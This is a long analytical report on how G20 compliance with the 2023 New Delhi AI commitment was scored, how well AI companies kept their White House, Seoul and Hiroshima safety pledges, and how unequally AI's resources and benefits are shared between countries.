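Checking all 290 promises for 20 members was impractical, so Raina and Batra selected nine, about 3% of the total. They aimed to reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and to allow comparison with other summits. The group also prefers promises that a government can keep at least partly within a year and whose results can be measured. It selected only the sentence on cooperation and further discussions from the AI paragraph, and did not score the three pledges that follow.

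Raina and Batra treat the aims in that sentence, such as sharing AI's benefits, as a single target, but they score only the two things the leaders said they would do to reach it. A member gets +1 if it both promoted international cooperation and furthered discussions on international governance, 0 if it only promoted cooperation, and −1 if it did neither.

The two parts overlap almost completely because the analysts treat talks on governance as a kind of cooperation. Any action that satisfies the governance part therefore satisfies the other. A member scores +1 rather than 0 if it acted to develop or assess norms, rules or standards for AI.

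Modest evidence can count, including sharing information, taking part in an international organisation, giving money, or just reaffirming the commitment in words, and the action need not be new. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), the edition that the analysts used, ranks actions by depth. Its domestic scale rises from a passing remark by an official to attending meetings, allocating money and staff, changing the law, and finally enforcement through the courts. The AI scoring rules don't use this ranking, so a government that passed a law and one that sent a delegate to a conference could both get +1.

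The group converts an average score S into a percentage P with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1). The result is 100% if every member scores +1 and 50% if every member scores 0, even though in the second case nobody has fully kept the promise. The percentage is therefore easy to misread. India fully complied with five of its nine New Delhi commitments, or 56%, partly complied with three and failed on one. Its average score was +0.44, which converts to 72%. *India meets 72% of G20 2023 goals, slips below bloc average* (Chaturvedi, 2024), in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, reported that India had achieved 72% of its commitments.

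### Argentina's nine actions

Two months before the final report, the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) put the average score for AI at +0.90, or 95%. Eighteen members already had +1, while Argentina and Mexico had 0. Argentina's entry listed three actions in the interim report and nine in the final one.

| Date | Action credited to Argentina | Who acted | In the interim report |
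|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2023 | Seminar on web accessibility and AI | Argentina, with a body of the Organization of American States | Yes |
| 11–12 October 2023 | Regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty" | Argentine ministries and organisations | Yes |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265, on AI for sustainable development | The UN General Assembly, by consensus | Yes |
| 2 May 2024 | Joining the Friends Group, which supports the G7's Hiroshima process | Argentina, alongside other countries | No |
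| 17 May 2024 | Adoption of the Council of Europe's AI convention | Argentina, dozens of other states and the EU | No |
| 13 June 2024 | Regional summit of parliamentarians in Buenos Aires | Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, with a UN forum | No |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311, on capacity building | The UN General Assembly, by consensus | No |
| 26 July 2024 | Declaration promising guidelines on AI at work | G20 labour ministers | No |
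| 13 September 2024 | Declaration reaffirming support for dialogue on AI | G20 digital economy ministers | No |

Argentina hosted or organised three of the nine. It chose to take part in two more, the Friends Group and the work on the convention, which others led. The remaining four were texts that Argentina accepted along with every other government present. Almost identical paragraphs about these texts appear in the entries for Australia, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so the texts are not evidence about Argentina in particular.

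The events Argentina organised are better evidence of effort, but they do not show that the G20 prompted it. The seminar took place 11 days after the leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration and was the third in a series, so Argentina had almost certainly planned it before the declaration, and probably the October conference too. Both events took place under a government that left office that December. Argentina hosted only one of the listed events under the next government, led by Javier Milei, and parliament organised it.

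It is unclear why Argentina's score rose from 0 to +1. In the interim report, the analysts wrote that it had not taken strong action on governance discussions, although the October conference had dealt with guidelines for regulating AI across the region, which seems to be what their rules require. The 0 was therefore arguably too harsh. In the final report, they based the +1 on the UN resolutions and on Argentina's "drafting and signing" of the Council of Europe convention. But their dated entry records only that Argentina was among the states that adopted the text. Adoption settles a treaty's wording, and each state then decides separately whether to sign. The summit in Buenos Aires, where legislators from the region discussed regulation and produced a working document, would have been a stronger reason for the +1, but they did not mention it in their verdict.

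Mexico's +1 is more doubtful. Raina and Batra write that Mexico fully complied, but also, in the same paragraph, that it "did not take strong action" to further discussions on international AI governance. The second statement may be left over from the interim report. If that statement is right, Mexico should have stayed at 0, and the average would have been +0.95, the same as for the commitment on climate funds.

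### The least that would have been enough

Under the scoring rules for AI, a single action could earn a +1. A minister's speech in favour of international AI standards, for example, would have furthered discussions on governance and so promoted cooperation. The analysts probably wanted more, since their verdicts refer to "strong action", a phrase that does not appear in those rules. The entries for Argentina, Australia, Russia and Saudi Arabia all list too much activity to show the minimum the analysts would have accepted.

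A score of −1 was almost impossible to get. In the interim report, Argentina's agreement to the March 2024 resolution counts as strong action to promote cooperation. The General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, so any UN member that raised no objection earned at least a 0, even without an AI policy. For the G20's 19 countries, the percentage could realistically range only from 50% to 100%.

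The analysts counted the G20's own texts as evidence towards the top score. When the digital economy ministers reaffirmed in September 2024 that they would promote international dialogue on AI, this counted as members keeping the promise of further discussions that their leaders had made in New Delhi. Signing a declaration at the Bletchley or Seoul summit also counted as keeping that promise.

One part of the Global Governance Program's 2020 manual defines compliance more strictly, requiring a "conscious new or altered effort" after the summit, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance has not complied. A passage that Kirton added that April relaxes this, so that an action need not be a deliberate result of the summit commitment. The AI scores follow the looser version, so they measure what governments did after New Delhi, but not how much of it they would have done anyway.

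### How AI compares with the other promises

The nine New Delhi commitments asked quite different things of governments. Raina and Batra give every member's score on each commitment.

| Commitment | Members at +1 | Members at −1 | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and hold further discussions on AI | 20 | 0 | +1.00 | 100% |
| Work to ease access to climate funds | 19 | 0 | +0.95 | 98% |
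| Provide high-quality education for all | 18 | 0 | +0.90 | 95% |
| Act on the Sustainable Development Goals | 14 | 0 | +0.70 | 85% |
| Ease access to vaccines and treatments | 13 | 0 | +0.65 | 83% |
| Address the economic effects of the war | 13 | 0 | +0.65 | 83% |
| Speed up innovation and investment in farming | 13 | 2 | +0.55 | 78% |
| Raise finance for poorer countries through the World Bank | 11 | 2 | +0.45 | 73% |
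| Help women into work and close the pay gap | 11 | 3 | +0.40 | 70% |

All seven scores of −1 are for promises that involve money or changes in the labour market. The two promises with the highest scores, on AI and climate funds, mainly involve cooperation or preparatory work. That fits the idea that easy promises score well, though nine cases are too few to prove it. Vague wording alone is not enough for a high score. The leaders' promise to "unite in our endeavour" against the economic effects of the war was at least as vague as the one on AI, but seven members got only partial credit for it.

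Russia had the lowest overall score of any member, an average of 0, and AI was the only one of the nine commitments on which it got +1.

There is no later AI score to compare with this one. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of that summit's 174 commitments, none of them on AI. The closest was a promise to work with digital platforms, such as social media companies, on transparency and responsibility. Compliance with it averaged +0.57, or 79%.

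The analysts marked that promise more strictly. To score +1, a member had to take strong action in meetings with both platforms and other interested parties, with evidence of what it contributed. Wu and Kaur count attending a meeting without such evidence as moderate action, worth at most 0. Argentina scored 0 despite a long list of meetings on data protection and transparency. Under a similar rule for AI, the four texts that Argentina had merely accepted would have counted for little. It might have kept its +1 because of the events it hosted, but other members' scores could well have fallen. The gap between 100% and 79% therefore comes partly from different marking and does not show that governments tried harder on AI.

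The Rio results also show how quickly compliance can change. The United States scored 94% on the New Delhi commitments but 27% on those from Rio, the lowest of any member. Most of the Rio monitoring period fell during Donald Trump's second presidency. The AI score only covers the period up to October 2024, three months before he returned to office, so it doesn't show how the United States has behaved since.

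No compliance score on AI for the Johannesburg summit appears to have been published by 6 December 2026. The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments in the summit's declaration. It judged most of them weak because they largely promised to continue existing work, and it expected governments to deliver little. It also noted that very few include any duty to monitor and report on progress. A separate study by the group measures how far the summit met the goals set for it, not what governments did afterwards.

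### Why members comply

The group has also used its scores to study why governments keep some promises and not others. Kirton gives an average of 71% across 447 assessments of G20 commitments since 2008. Compliance is highest on macroeconomic policy, at 81%, and lowest on regional security, at 48%, though the security figure comes from a single assessment. Digital commitments average 75%. The most recent digital assessments he lists are for the 2021 summit, so this figure apparently leaves out the perfect score for New Delhi.

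His colleagues have looked for features of commitments that are associated with higher compliance. For climate commitments, these include short deadlines, meetings of the responsible ministers and a reference to the main international organisation in the field. For employment, they include specific tools and follow-up, and for gender, self-monitoring by members. AI is one of the factors listed for digital commitments, which suggests that governments comply more often with those that concern AI.

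These findings are correlations, some from small samples. There are only 19 digital assessments, so if researchers test enough features, one or two will probably appear to matter by chance. It is also unclear what causes what. Kirton thinks the evidence on balance favours making more commitments on a subject, because macroeconomic policy has both the most commitments and the best compliance. But leaders may write more about the economy because their governments already care about it, and development, which has the second-largest number of commitments, scores only 68%.

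G20 members complied fully with the New Delhi commitment on AI, although it had no deadlines or monitoring. The simplest explanation is that it required too little to need them. Deadlines and monitoring matter more when a government would rather not keep its promise.

### Is it fair to score a promise to talk?

Critics can object that governments keep a promise to talk just by talking, so a perfect score was almost inevitable, and that the score doesn't show whether AI is better governed. The monitors can fairly reply to the first objection that their job is to measure what leaders promised. If they marked governments down for not signing a treaty that nobody had offered, the score would reflect the analysts' own hopes. Scores for different promises also couldn't be usefully compared, since each team would hope for something different.

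The scoring is in some tension with the Global Governance Program's own rules. When a commitment has both an aim and an action, the program advises analysts to give more weight to whichever comes first in the text. The aims come first in the AI sentence, which favours checking whether members shared benefits and reduced risks. But in the verdicts for Argentina, Russia and others, the analysts wrote only that the members' actions "demonstrated intent" to do so. This narrower reading is probably better, since the leaders stated these only as aims, but a score based on it is not evidence that anyone shared AI's benefits.

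The reply that the record shows real activity is also partly right. Governments were busier with AI diplomacy than they had been in 2022. The AI chapter has about 85 pages of dated and sourced entries, which are useful even to a reader who ignores the scores. Saudi Arabia, for example, launched a generative AI programme to support research and policy development in the 15 members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, which it had founded. Australia exchanged experience with the EU on putting the AI Act into practice.

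But much of this activity took place within rival groups of countries. Russia got credit for planning AI cooperation with "friendly countries", consulting China on military AI and signing a memorandum with Iran on research into AI ethics. Australia got credit for joining an American-led declaration on military AI. Each counts as international cooperation under the monitors' definition, which requires only that two or more countries work towards the same end. Coordination on frontier AI would require the rival groups to agree with each other, and 20 separate scores of +1 don't measure whether they did.

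### What a test of binding coordination would measure

Analysts testing for binding coordination would first have to ask whether each government had accepted a legal duty. They would then look for a domestic law that lets the government enforce that duty on companies, and for cases where a company changed its behavior as a result, such as by delaying a model that had failed a safety test. They would need to know whether another government or an independent inspector could check compliance, and what happened to those who broke the rules. They would also need a baseline, so that a government got no credit for activities it had already planned, such as a seminar.

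The members' scores should not all count equally. The present method gives Argentina's score the same weight as that of the United States. If the United States and China refused to follow a rule on frontier AI and the other 18 members followed it, the simple average would be 16 divided by 20, or +0.80, which the formula converts to 90%.

The Global Governance Program suggests multiplying compliance by the size of each member's economy to estimate its potential impact. For frontier AI, computing power would be a better weight. The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If those two failed to comply and the other 18 members complied fully, the weighted average would be −0.80, or 10%, even if the 18 had all the remaining computing power. The same behaviour would look like near-complete success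 if all members were weighted equally.

A test is also useful only if a government can fail it. Only one of the nine actions credited to Argentina, the adoption of the convention, could lead to a legal duty, and only if Argentina then signed and ratified the convention and it came into force.

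## Whether AI companies kept the pledges governments obtained

Compliance scores for G20 members leave out the private companies that build nearly all frontier models. Governments have dealt with those companies largely by asking for voluntary commitments, which Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats as the form of governance actually operating for the most capable AI systems. The companies' later conduct is therefore some of the best evidence of whether the diplomacy of 2023 affected the technology.

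At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some access followed later that year, when the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

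### Three sets of pledges

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the first four of the eight commitments, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four commitments are to develop ways of marking AI-made images and audio, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

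The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it did not apply to a company whose new models were less powerful than its competitors' best. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

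The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at Seoul in May 2024, are narrower and more demanding. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set out when a model's risks would be intolerable and how the company would keep them below that level. If it could not, then "in the extreme" it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is the only promise in the three sets that could stop a company from building one.

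The same text left each company to choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It also allowed the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs, including the one about stopping, to "evolve in the future", provided the companies published their reasons.

Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima code is less demanding. Since 7 February 2025, organisations have been able to fill in a questionnaire on how they apply the code. It covers seven areas, including risk identification, information security and content authentication, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them.

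| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Participants | 7 companies at first, later 16 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | 44 organisations by November 2026 |
| Main task | Eight kinds of safety and research work | Publish a framework with danger thresholds and follow it | Answer a questionnaire |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None; the OECD encourages yearly updates |
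| Official check on compliance | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

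The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple came last at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The average does not represent frontier AI developers well, because the 16 signatories include Adobe, Salesforce and other companies that mainly sell software to businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. These six averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%.

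Of the eight commitments, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The 22.9% average that Wang and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper can't be right. Companies were scored on three questions for this commitment, and none of the other five got all three points, so the average across all 16 companies could not have been above 20.8%.

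The companies' highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-made content, but it overstates their performance. Eight of them make no audio or image models and received full marks largely for that reason. Each got four points this way, as many as Apple earned in total.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it therefore scores the same as one that doesn't guard them at all. A detailed account of the defences would help a thief, so silence can be sensible. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

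The method can also overstate what the companies did, because it relies on their descriptions of their own work. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is best read as the share of the promised work for which the public can find some evidence. The companies may have done more or less than that.

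Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. This item matters more for international coordination than most of the others, since a government can share little with other governments about unreleased models if it knows nothing about them.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

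The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies had to produce a document by a set date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly met every part of the pledge. The ten included Meta, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

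xAI had published only a draft. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that as well, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that leading companies usually publish alongside a new model, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI had never made the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to disclose what its models could do.

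By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ten of them had signed at Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver and G42. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among four companies that joined later.

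The other eight signatories were up to ten months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight defaulters, including every Chinese signatory. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's strongest models, were not among the 20 signatories.

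Some of the companies that published a framework left out commitments they had promised to include. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only six did both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42), and Cohere did neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On 65 criteria, the scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had exceeded the company's risk limit.

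This is a harsh standard for an industry that has been writing such documents only since 2023. The comparison between companies is harder for them to dismiss, because one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most could therefore have promised much more without devising new practices. The scores measure only the documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework.

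### Who has filed a Hiroshima report

Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. By 19 November 2026, the OECD's list had grown to 60 reports from 44 organisations in 11 countries. Japan had 11 of these organisations, France 10, the United States nine and Canada five. Germany and South Korea had two each, and Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg and Romania had one each. No organisation from Britain or Italy had filed a report, though both countries belong to the G7.

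The growth in reporting has added little on frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported in the first round, and Amazon is the only other very large developer to have joined since. Meta, xAI and Mistral were not on the list, and neither was any Chinese company. Organisations must be based in an eligible jurisdiction, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This may explain why no Chinese company has filed, but it doesn't explain why Meta hasn't. In May, OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations, including Mistral, had pledged to report using a new version of the questionnaire.

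Many of the newer participants use AI or build products with it. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. A South Korean preparatory school has been on the list since the first round. The OECD designed the new version partly to attract small and medium-sized firms. Participation also seems to follow diplomacy. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and all ten French organisations filed after France took over the G7 presidency and hosted the relaunch.

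### Companies that changed their promises

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quoted the original wording, which said Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

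On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped this commitment to a unilateral pause. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

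The argument is reasonable, because a pause by one company gives little protection if a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later. But Anthropic already had plenty of rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to pause is tested only when pausing would hurt the company. The Seoul commitments might have helped by getting 16 companies to make the same promise at once. But each company set its own thresholds, so none could count on the others to stop at the same point.

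Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports that outside reviewers may examine. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company had basically given up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it judged reasonable. He still thought withdrawing a promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later.

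Anthropic probably did not break the letter of the Seoul commitments. It gave its reasons in public, and the clause about evolving approaches covers the paragraph on stopping. Its version history lists four more versions of its policy by 8 July 2026, with marked-up copies showing the changes.

OpenAI has also changed its framework, adding a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company can lower the standards of all the others.

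In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again. Its Astra model had come close to the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The version that METR examined requires safeguards for a model that reaches a critical threshold even during development, so changing the threshold could have immediate consequences. The rewrite might reflect lessons from a real incident, or it might spare the company an expensive requirement. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power, which suggests that it was not just seeking the cheapest option.

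When a company revises its commitments, outsiders often can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification, and noted that some companies publish no record of changes. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such revisions publicly.

### From pledges to law

Supporters of the Seoul commitments presented them as a first step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected them to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously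 have to follow.

Much of this happened. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies, and its December 2025 edition covered twelve. Most of the twelve now name similar dangers, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Journalists and researchers could grade the companies only because the companies had made a promise. GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

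The evidence that the pledges improved companies' internal practices is weaker. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reports that the OECD's analysis of the first Hiroshima reports found many organisations developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* records that participants told the organisers reporting had brought them internal benefits. But the organisations were describing themselves, and those with little to show were free not to file. Some of the companies would also have tested their models without the pledges, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks before Seoul.

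The main objection to the pledges is that the signatories write their own duties and can rewrite them. The companies mostly delivered what was easy, such as reports on their models' abilities, which every White House signatory published and which also help to sell the product. They did worse on pledges that cost money, exposed them to outside scrutiny or could delay a release. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which could have hurt the company more than any of its other pledges. None of the studies described here tested whether any company has held back a model because of a pledge.

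Legislation doesn't automatically solve this problem. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer still writes its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to stop at a precise threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate", so developers have a reason to be vague.

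One remedy is outside review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a company could first translate each commitment into specific controls, as firms already do for financial audits, so that a reviewer could check whether each control was in place. Governments could also specify what a framework must contain. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models are expected to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

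## How far AI's benefits have been shared between countries

The companies' pledges dealt mostly with AI's risks. The G20 leaders in New Delhi had also wanted to "equitably share its benefits", but they did not say how, with whom or who would pay. A government could claim to be sharing the benefits if it shipped chips to Kenya, or if it pointed out that Kenyans can already use chatbots.

### What there is to share

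*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. A finer division into use of models, model weights, computing power, money and skills makes it easier to see who would have to give up what.

Developers give up least when they share AI by letting people abroad use their models. A company that opens its chatbot to another country gains customers, and it loses out only if it charges less than it could or uses scarce computing power on people who pay little. By early 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but a developer or its government can end that access at any time.

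When a developer publishes its model weights, anyone can run and alter the model, though they still need suitable hardware. The developer then captures less of the wealth the model produces and may face rivals who build on it, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). It also gives up control permanently, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

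Computing power is harder to give away because two users can't fully use the same chip at once. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, found that chip production had come to limit the expansion of AI computing, so a chip that goes to a university in Nairobi is unavailable to an American laboratory. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could pool machines, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, or offer cloud computing subsidies, which a donor can easily increase or withdraw.

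Recipients can spend money on whatever they lack most, such as electricity, but the money has to come from taxpayers or the owners of AI companies. Some proposals would have the companies hand over part of their profits or shares. One is the Windfall Clause, a promise made in advance to give away a portion of any extraordinarily large profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites it as an example of deliberate sharing, as opposed to diffusion through markets.

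A donor spends some teaching time and fees to share AI skills, and a company that trains people to use its own product may recover much of that through sales. The recipient country's main worry is that the trained people will emigrate. As one would expect, governments have mostly been readiest to promise skills and least ready to promise money and chips.

### What governments have offered since 2023

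The two UN resolutions of 2024 that counted towards the G20's compliance scores were about sharing AI, and neither requires any government to spend money. The United States led the first, 78/265, China led the second, 78/311, and each country supported the other's text. The American resolution encourages governments to help developing countries gain access to safe AI and close the gap in digital technology. The Chinese resolution concentrates on capacity building. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that China could cite against American limits on chip sales.

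In September 2024 the US State Department and a group of American technology companies started the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI and pledged $100 million for capacity building and access in developing countries. The Biden administration ended four months later, and it is unclear how much of the pledge was paid.

The UN has tried to raise larger sums. António Guterres, its Secretary-General, sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists among the UN's steps. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI. In July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal.

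South Africa's G20 presidency went furthest in identifying what developing countries lacked. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a chair's statement issued in Cape Town that September, acknowledged an "AI for Africa Initiative" that the African Union had developed with South Africa. The participants said they would promote access to computing power, training, representative data and infrastructure in Africa, and they encouraged "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources". They also welcomed a new UNESCO facility to advise governments on AI policy, and encouraged technology companies to contribute to AI development in the countries whose data the companies profit from.

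At the Johannesburg summit two months later, the United Arab Emirates, attending as a guest, promised $1 billion for AI projects in African countries, the largest sum announced there.

The declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi AI summit took note of a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources and promoted a shared collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy. Microsoft said there that it was on track to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to lower-income countries. That is far more than any government has promised, but a company investing in data centres owns them and expects customers to pay to use them.

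At Chapel Hill in September 2026, the G20 ministers agreed on the AI Prosperity Objectives, nine things they "will seek to" do. All nine concern skills and work, such as training certificates, apprenticeships and AI literacy for teachers. In the fourth, which comes closest to sharing computing power, the ministers envisage partnerships, including industry-funded PhD programmes, that would let students use high-performance computers. The ministers refer throughout to "our peoples", so each government could meet the objectives by training its own population. They mention countries outside the G20 only in the last two words, "and beyond".

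The ministers relied on private companies, universities and research institutions to support the objectives through a pledge called the AI Prosperity Compact. The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a single page with a blank for the signatory's name. The signatory promises to invest in training "on a voluntary basis" and to prioritise "the prosperity of all our workers". A company could reasonably claim to have kept that promise by training only its own staff in California.

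| Initiative | Sum pledged | Sum known to have been paid |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, 2024 | None stated | None stated |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Unclear |
| AI for Africa Initiative, 2025 | None stated | None stated |
| United Arab Emirates' offer to Africa, 2025 | $1 billion | Unclear |
| Access measures in the New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | None stated | None stated |
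| Proposed UN Global Fund on AI | None known; the target is $3 billion | None known |
| G20 AI Prosperity Objectives and Compact, 2026 | None stated | None stated |

The G20's own commitment to computing power in Africa weakened over that year. In Cape Town, at a meeting South Africa chaired largely without the United States, the participants said they would promote access to it. At the later meeting in Chapel Hill, which the United States chaired, the ministers only affirmed "the value of investing" in it.

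### How unequally AI is distributed

The UN panel estimates that only 10% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters in 2025 was outside the United States and China. This matches an estimate for May 2025 from Epoch AI, an American research institute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of this kind and estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, because many owners disclose little, but considers the split between countries broadly representative. A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since a company in Lagos can rent servers in Virginia.

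Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate of where AI chips have gone since 2022. It uses a different method, based on customs records and figures on domestic chip production. In October 2026 it put the American share at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the share of poorer countries must be much smaller. The earlier estimate for other countries was 10%, but it covered only large clusters, so the higher figure isn't evidence that they are catching up.

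Investment is even more concentrated. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese total, according to Shimabukuro (2026), who cites Stanford University's AI Index. Private investment is a less reliable measure for China, where the state provides much of the funding. Scoop's *AI's $4.8 Trillion Future* (2025) reports a UN finding that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of the world's private investment in research and development across all technologies.

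AI use is spread much more evenly between countries than chips or money. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) measures it as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft derives the figures from usage data on its own systems and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access. The figures are probably least reliable in countries where people go online mainly by phone, including much of Africa.

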